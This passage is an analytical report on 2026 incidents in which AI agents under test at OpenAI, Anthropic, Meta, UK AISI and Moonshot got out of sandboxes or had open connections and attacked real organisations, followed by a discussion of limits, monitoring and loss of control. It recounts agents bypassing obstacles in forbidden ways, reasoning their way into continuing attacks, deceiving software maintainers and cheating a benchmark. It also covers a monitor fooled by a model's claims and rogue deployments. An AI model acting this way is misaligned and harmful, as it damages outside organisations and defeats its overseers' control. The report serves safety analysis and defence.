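The model behind most of the attack made this worse. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and never meant to release it. Agents that reasoned more were more likely to find and use the board. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for bypassing technical obstacles in forbidden ways, and OpenAI found that such attempts became more common during one of this model's training runs.

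The agents also ran without the production set-up, meaning the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the production set-up reduced the rate of such compromises by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI attributes the result to ChatGPT's set-up in one passage of its report and to Codex's in another, and does not give the underlying rates.

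The hundredfold reduction applies to each agent's likelihood of attacking, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems under test conditions, the production set-up would cut the number from 1,000 to ten. On 10 July a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and passed them to all the others. The production set-up would have made the incident less likely, but with this many connected agents, OpenAI still needed a boundary that could contain them.

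### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. It found six in which a Claude model had got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups them into three incidents, because four of the runs attacked the same company.

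In these cases, there was no barrier to break. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but through a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open. The six runs involved three models:

| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with the same name as the fictional target; credentials and several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
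| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 real systems that ran its harmful software package; a security company's credentials and infrastructure | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was simulated |
| An internal research model | One company's online application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The public registry automatically removed Mythos 5's package about an hour after the model published it. The tests also ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, so the damage affected outsiders.

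The six runs don't mean that Claude misbehaves once in every 23,500 tests. A run without a working internet connection couldn't have reached an outside company, so it doesn't show what the model would have done if it had been connected.

The earliest of these runs dated from April. The transcripts had recorded the attacks, but nobody searched them for attacks until about three months later, when Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations that it reached first had not noticed anything either.

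In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, and noted that its newest model was the one that stopped. It withdrew much of that interpretation on 9 September. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems, bringing the total to seven runs. Because its first search had missed this incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

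Anthropic also reran the models from points partway through the first three incidents, sometimes changing the evidence available to them. Mythos 5 still attacked when the signs that the target was real were clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. The internal research model continued its attack on most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

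Anthropic now blames two faults in the models as well as the open connection. One is biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other is recklessness in pursuit of the task. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell what they would do on the real internet.

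METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's view of Anthropic's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review is based only on that report, not on the investigation.

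### Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and Kimi K3

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another company during a test. According to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026), an error by Meta's testing partner had given the model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed people who identify the partner as Irregular and say that the model changed the other company's internal systems. Meta promised Fortune (2026) a full retrospective. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked about the sandbox, the monitoring and who approves tests with reduced safeguards.

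The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately allowed agents internet access during a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the test with seven models. In ten runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainers of a public software project into accepting malicious code. A maintainer refused it, and AISI found no resulting harm. The sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

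Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got online while the security firm Frontier Security was testing it. It downloaded the test's answers but attacked nobody (The Next Web, *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox*, 2026). *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Frontier Security blames the model's lack of guardrails for the escape, while AISI blames the way the tester had configured the environment.

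### Configuration, behaviour or response?

The larger incidents are disputed in the same way. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* argues that Anthropic had one problem in its testing supply chain rather than four separate model failures, because one partner built all four environments. Anthropic agrees that a closed connection would have prevented the incidents. A closed connection would probably have prevented Meta's too.

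Configuration explains less at AISI, where every run had an open connection and most agents still kept to the task. Mythos 5 took harmful actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 (3%) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with other models. These percentages are rough, because one agent carried out most of the actions and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. But the models had the same kind of access, so configuration can't fully explain the difference between them. AISI adds that faulty instructions made some tasks look unsolvable within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault.

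OpenAI's case is the clearest failure of response. On 27 June its staff knew that agents were using the package server to communicate and to move through the network. Had they stopped the tests and closed those routes, the July attack would probably not have happened. Detection was slow elsewhere too:

| Incident | Harmful activity outside the test | Tester found it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 July (first code run at Hugging Face) | 19 July | 8 days |
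| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | Up to about three months |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | About seven months |
| UK AISI | From 25 July | 28 July | Up to three days |

The explanations are compatible, and each suggests a different fix. Closing the connection is the easiest and most reliable one when a test doesn't need the internet. It wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where the connection was officially closed and agents found another way out. When an agent must be online to do its job, as at AISI, only its own behaviour and someone's supervision protect the public.

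Some observers doubt the disclosures. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins calls OpenAI's first announcement "very obviously a PR announcement first". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues instead that few people were ready to face what the attack implied. Its writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Hutchins may be right about the tone, since a laboratory can gain from seeming to have a formidable model. But a publicity motive doesn't explain why Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI knew about its own part in it, or why OpenAI's later report describes warnings that the company failed to act on.

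### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first cut off outbound access for its test containers and removed Artifactory from that environment. It then began a longer redesign, which was still under way when it published its report:

- High-risk or untrusted code from models has to run inside virtual machines.
- Two separate network layers restrict each of these workloads, one at the sandbox and one across the surrounding group of computers.
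- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach.
- New tools will let staff stop tests across the company by type of work, agent or test.

The second network layer helps only if it can fail separately from the first. If each layer let through one attack in 100 and their failures were independent, both would fail in one attack in 10,000. But a service that both layers allow would let an attack through both, as the package server might have done in July. The third change is therefore as important as the second.

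OpenAI also requires automatic monitoring of the reasoning that its stronger models write while they use tools in training and tests. A serious alert now pages staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule would have changed the decision of 27 June, when staff confirmed the activity was real and let it continue. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alarm would have come two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

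According to OpenAI, the new monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this incident, so they might not work as well on a different one. Anthropic tested similar monitors on its own incidents, and they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably caught this behaviour.

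### What carries over to ordinary companies

The rates of misbehaviour in these tests don't apply to ordinary use. An agent that answers a shop's emails isn't told to hack anything, and customers get safeguards that the tests lacked. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found that auto mode would have blocked two of its first three incidents.

The behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests. On 8 May, during training, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to get online by attacking the package server, but failed. Ordinary companies often set impossible tasks by accident, through a dead link or an expired password. The PocketOS agent, for example, looked for another credential when one didn't work. A company can reduce this risk by giving its agents an explicit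 way to report that a task can't be done, and by accepting that report as a result.

The environments also had weaknesses found in many companies, such as a package server that everything uses and a credential that several programs share. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its tests relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that this configuration was wrong. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before every test that the sandbox is closed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. An ordinary company can at least try to open an outside connection from inside the agent's environment, which would have exposed Anthropic's error in minutes.

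Anthropic also recommends writing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the agent that it has no access. If a statement about the environment is false, the agent may treat real systems as part of an exercise. An instruction still applies when nothing blocks access, although the agent may not follow it.

Companies that run no agents can still be attacked by someone else's. Hugging Face was attacked partly through credentials that its users had left in public. Basic measures would have stopped some of the other intrusions, since Claude got in through weak passwords and pages that required no login. In the AISI incident, the malicious code failed because a maintainer read it and rejected it. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on a person's vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

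## Do these limits reduce the risk of losing control of AI?

A company that limits its agents is usually protecting its own data and money. Many researchers and governments worry about a larger risk, which they call loss of control: AI systems could act outside anyone's control, and regaining control could be very difficult or impossible. The same limits can make this less likely, but how much they help depends on how capable agents become and whether people keep the limits in place.

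### From a deleted database to a permanent loss

Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the outcome must be. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, announced in February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, that edition finds that the risk of losing control remains, and that autonomous systems make it harder for people to step in and limit damage.

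The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a broader definition of loss of control, which covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Taken literally, this includes the Replit deletion, in which the agent ignored repeated instructions to change nothing.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, think the code's drafters can't have meant that. They propose a scale based on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

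| Degree | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm that people can easily contain | An agent deletes a company's database |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical systems and resists removal |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, for ever | Human extinction |

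Stix and colleagues classify the Replit deletion as Deviation, which they don't count as loss of control. The example of bounded loss comes from a published scenario in which hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but recovery takes a long time.

The line between the first two degrees is a loss of about $1.4 billion, which is a US government threshold for national-level events, adjusted for inflation. To see where other writers' worries fall, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of losing control. Only 12 had enough detail for a cost estimate. Eight of these were bounded and four ended in extinction, and the cheapest cost about $30 billion. They converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

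score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The online shop's invented worst case of $432,000 in bad refunds would score 38, and the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62. The scores look close because the scale is logarithmic. The top of the scale, $550 trillion, is more than a billion times the shop's loss.

Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, because the scenarios they found seldom indicate how hard the harm would be to interrupt. As a result, harm that nobody can stop can get a low score. Suppose an agent left copies of itself on a few neglected servers, where they did $10,000 of damage a year, and nobody could find them all. It would score lower than the shop's agent, even though the shop can stop its agent. A scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* handles this better, because its top level describes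 the state of the controls as well as the harm. At that level, the controls are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures don't work.

### The case for limiting access

To reduce the risk, Stix and colleagues recommend limiting an AI system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the job and the setting, such as answering emails at a shop or helping to run a power grid. Affordances are the system's means of affecting the world, such as a refund tool. Permissions are what it may do with those means, such as refunding up to $50. An organisation should keep AI out of some high-stakes settings, remove tools the task doesn't need, and apply least privilege to the rest, which means granting only the permissions the task requires.

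They chose these three because researchers don't agree on which abilities or tendencies would let a model cause loss of control, or at what level those become dangerous. An organisation can deny an agent access to the power grid without first settling those questions.

These limits also work regardless of why an agent misbehaves. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which they expect to continue even if researchers solve alignment. The website deletion of July 2026, in which an agent mistook a live database for a disposable one, looks like a malfunction. An aligned model could make the same mistake in a hospital.

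Limits also give people more time to act. At a company, they may give staff the half hour needed to stop an agent. For society, keeping agents out of critical systems for some years would give researchers longer to work on alignment, though the extra time helps only if somebody uses it.

These limits can greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but they can't eliminate it. Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have or could get enough access and ability to cause loss of control as soon as something triggers it. From then on, people would have to prevent such a trigger indefinitely. Suppose the chance of a trigger is 1% a year and good limits reduce it to 0.1%. The chance of at least one trigger over 50 years then falls from about 40% to about 5%.

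### A barrier works only while it is stronger than the agent

A sandbox that contains today's agents may not contain next year's. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of how quickly a sandbox can become inadequate. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. AISI planted a weak route for models to find in some earlier tests, but not in this one.

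GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer.

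Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. No security team was watching, so the result doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though it didn't give them any passwords.

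The error makes the test less like an outside attack and more like a rogue agent problem, because a company's own agent already works inside the network and usually has a credential.

Defenders still have a good reply, which is that a barrier doesn't have to hold for ever. It has to hold until somebody stops the agent:

time to notice + time to stop < time to break through

A company that noticed the agent within an hour and stopped it within another would have about 13 hours to spare at the median of 15.4 hours. It would also be in time for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. OpenAI took eight days to notice its agents at Hugging Face, which would have been far too late. The reply therefore depends on detection, which Zero Energy didn't test. It also gets weaker if later models are faster, as GPT-6.2 Astra was.

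Stronger barriers still make a difference. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the "Elite" class. Companies can also use capable models for defence. At about $168 a run, a company could afford to have a model attack a copy of its network every week and then repair the weaknesses it found. OpenAI reserves the version with fewer refusals for approved security users, so not every company could do this.

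Some limits also work without having to outmatch the agent. An agent can't leak records it can't reach, or misuse a credential that doesn't exist. It can still try to reach the records by another route, so removing access works best when few routes remain.

### Good behaviour under observation

Many organisations plan to give agents more freedom as they show good behaviour, through trust scores or phased deployment, but an agent may behave well only where somebody is checking.

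Suppose the shop thinks there is a 1% chance that its model goes wrong on one task in 100, and it then watches the model complete 1,000 tasks without a fault. The chance that the model has this flaw falls to less than one in a million:

(0.01 × 0.99^1000) ÷ (0.01 × 0.99^1000 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0000004

Now suppose the 1% is the chance that the model misbehaves only when nobody is checking. A model with that flaw and a model without it would both complete the observed tasks, so the chance would still be 1% after 1,000 observed tasks or a million more.

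Monitoring is getting less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

A good record may not carry over to the next model either. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Every action was simulated, and the filters that would normally block such attacks were off. But in Anthropic's simulation of one of its own incidents, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions less often than the older one.

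An agent may behave well only because it knows it is being watched. The best reply to this objection is to set the most important limits without relying on trust. If the shop caps refunds at $50 because of what a bad refund costs, the cap works the same whether or not the agent knows that someone is watching. The objection is then mainly a reason not to raise the cap after a good month. It has more force where a company has to rely on the agent's judgement, because no fixed rule can replace the missing evidence of how the agent behaves when unwatched.

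### Ten thousand copies with the same flaw

A company usually sets limits for each agent, but its agents may all be copies of one model. If 10,000 agents can each lose at most $500, together they can lose up to $5 million.

That matters little if the agents fail separately and a great deal if they fail together. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance each day of losing its full $500. The table compares separate faults with a single fault that affects every copy, such as a bad update or a sentence that all of them misread.

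| Invented example | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per day | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| A bad day | More than $15,000, less than once in a million days | $5 million, about once in 1,000 days |

The average is the same in both columns, so a company that looks only at averages won't see the difference. It may not find the difference in its records either. With a shared fault, the company has about a 69% chance of a full year of perfect results, and it could still lose $5 million the next day.

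Copies sometimes act alike. In the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board quickly joined in. They were also reading one another's messages, so shared training may explain only part of why they acted alike.

A company can answer this objection by also limiting the total. If its payment system stops all agents' refunds once they add up to $50,000 in a day, the shared fault costs $50,000 instead of $5 million. The company can also update 100 agents first and wait a few days before updating the other 9,900. Using models from two suppliers may help, although both could be vulnerable to the same attack, such as prompt injection.

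No company can cap the total damage that agents cause across all companies. If each agent caused $500 of damage, 2.8 million would have to fail together to reach the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues no longer class an event as a Deviation. One widely used model could have that many copies running across thousands of companies, each with sensible limits of its own. Only the model's supplier or a regulator is in a position to see the total across companies. Stix and colleagues advise assessing how a failure could spread between connected systems, including those that don't use AI, before deploying an agent among them.

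### Pressure to widen permissions

All these limits depend on people keeping them. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition leads every leading AI company to invest too little in safety because falling behind is too damaging. Stix and colleagues expect that similar economic and strategic pressure will lead people to deploy AI in riskier settings with broader permissions.

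A company can gain financially from loosening these limits even when the expected losses to everyone exceed the savings. Suppose wider permissions would save it $100,000 a year but bring a 1% yearly chance of a $25 million accident, of which $5 million would fall on the company and the rest on other people. The company's expected loss is $50,000 a year, so it gains by widening the permissions, but the total expected loss, including the company's share, is $250,000 a year.

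Laboratories face the same criticism. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic's revised safety policy no longer committed the company to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model.

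People may also hand over authority because they want to. If a board decides that an agent should run purchasing without approvals, no barrier has failed and the agent isn't rogue. Nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had already written rules that let some commands run without asking. Each decision can be reasonable, but after enough of them, nobody may understand the purchasing system well enough to take back control. The Institute for Security and Technology considers gradual loss of control the most likely kind. Stix and colleagues call it a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to tell when people lost control. They also warn that future systems could talk poorly informed users into granting more access.

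These limits only partly answer this objection, because no technical limit can stop a system's owner from deciding to do without one. But removing a written limit does at least leave a record and give others a chance to object. An administrator can also prevent individual users from removing it.

Outside rules can change whether a company gains from giving an agent wider permissions. If the company above had to pay for the whole accident, wider permissions would cost it an expected $250,000 to save $100,000. California's Senate Bill 53 already makes leading AI developers report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, and the EU's code asks developers to assess the risk of losing control. These duties apply to the companies that build models, so they don't affect how many permissions a shop gives its support agent.

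### The strongest models run inside laboratories

The shop's refund cap has no effect on an agent inside an AI laboratory. Laboratories use their newest models before anyone else does, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as in the incidents that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs by itself without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

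METR had unusual access, including to the models' unedited written reasoning, but the companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.

Much of the reassurance in a later assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), comes from the models' weaknesses. The report considers whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe, and treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It argues that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about, or that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic considers prevention only "somewhat likely" if a model had a hidden misalignment affecting everything it did, but thinks such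 a misalignment is very unlikely.

In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

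They describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

A judgement that risk is low because models have limited capabilities goes out of date as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. If models speed up that research, the next ones will arrive sooner, and laboratories will have less time to strengthen their safeguards.

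Laboratories can limit their own agents. They have skilled security staff and own the systems the agents run on. Anthropic's risk report lists sandboxes, monitoring and code review among its internal safeguards, and OpenAI's redesign after the Hugging Face attack uses many of the measures a careful company would. But customers can't see whether a laboratory applies these measures, and Calvin complains that an Anthropic compliance framework has no binding rules on internal use. A laboratory's assurance that it limits its own agents is convincing only if outsiders can check it, as METR has begun to do.

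### Security engineering and alignment

Some people, including Kranz and CEPA, lean towards the view that ordinary security engineering will be enough, because they regard AI as software with familiar faults. The incidents so far are good evidence for this view. PocketOS had a token with too many permissions in a stray file, OpenAI's test runs shared a credential, and Anthropic's had an open internet connection. Security engineers knew how to fix all of these problems long before language models existed.

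Banks also provide a long-standing precedent for this argument. They have always employed some dishonest people, and they manage without knowing what each clerk wants by limiting what any one person can do, checking the accounts and prosecuting thieves. On this view, a company that treats an agent as a fast, unreliable clerk needs no theory of alignment.

The comparison with clerks is imperfect, because a clerk can't make 10,000 copies of themselves and usually fears prison. More seriously, the view assumes that good engineering will keep working as agents improve. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, and the two Astra models still broke into it in every completed run, although nobody was defending it at the time. OpenAI's agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, which a checklist of known faults would have missed.

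At the other end of the debate, some people think only aligned models can prevent a loss of control. Benton gives one of their main premises, that within a couple of years there may be agents smarter than any human, with aims that differ from ours and "capabilities we can't effectively constrain". If that is right, limits will fail when people need them most, and safety will depend on the models' aims.

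A second argument for this position applies even if agents aren't superhuman. An agent needs some power to do its job, and limits that leave it this power can't stop the agent from misusing it. When Hu and colleagues blocked the code-changing model's access to the fault reports, every attack failed, but so did every repair. Similarly, an agent that manages a hospital's operating schedule has to be able to move operations. The hospital can limit how many it moves in an hour, but must rely on the agent to move the right ones.

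Nobody can yet confirm that a model is aligned, which is a problem for this camp. Jurkovic and colleagues weren't satisfied with the evidence from a company that works hard on alignment. AISI writes that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and takes this as a reason for more oversight. Waiting for aligned models would also leave companies with no way to limit the damage from agents they already use, and even an aligned model could mistake one database for another.

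Mowshowitz describes a similar split over Anthropic. People who think safety mainly needs operational excellence and sincere concern see some poor operations that they can expect Anthropic to fix. For people who think the problems go well beyond that, the outlook is "rather grim for everyone".

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides focusing on different parts of the scale. For deleted databases and stolen credentials, the security engineers have the better case, since known measures would have prevented most of the harm. For bounded or strict loss of control, there are no incidents to learn from, so both sides are extrapolating. Running Zero Energy again with a professional security team on duty would help. If the team stopped the models in nearly every run, security engineering would seem likely to remain sufficient for longer. If the models usually finished before anyone noticed,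 the case for relying on barriers would be much weaker, even for agents that companies can already buy.
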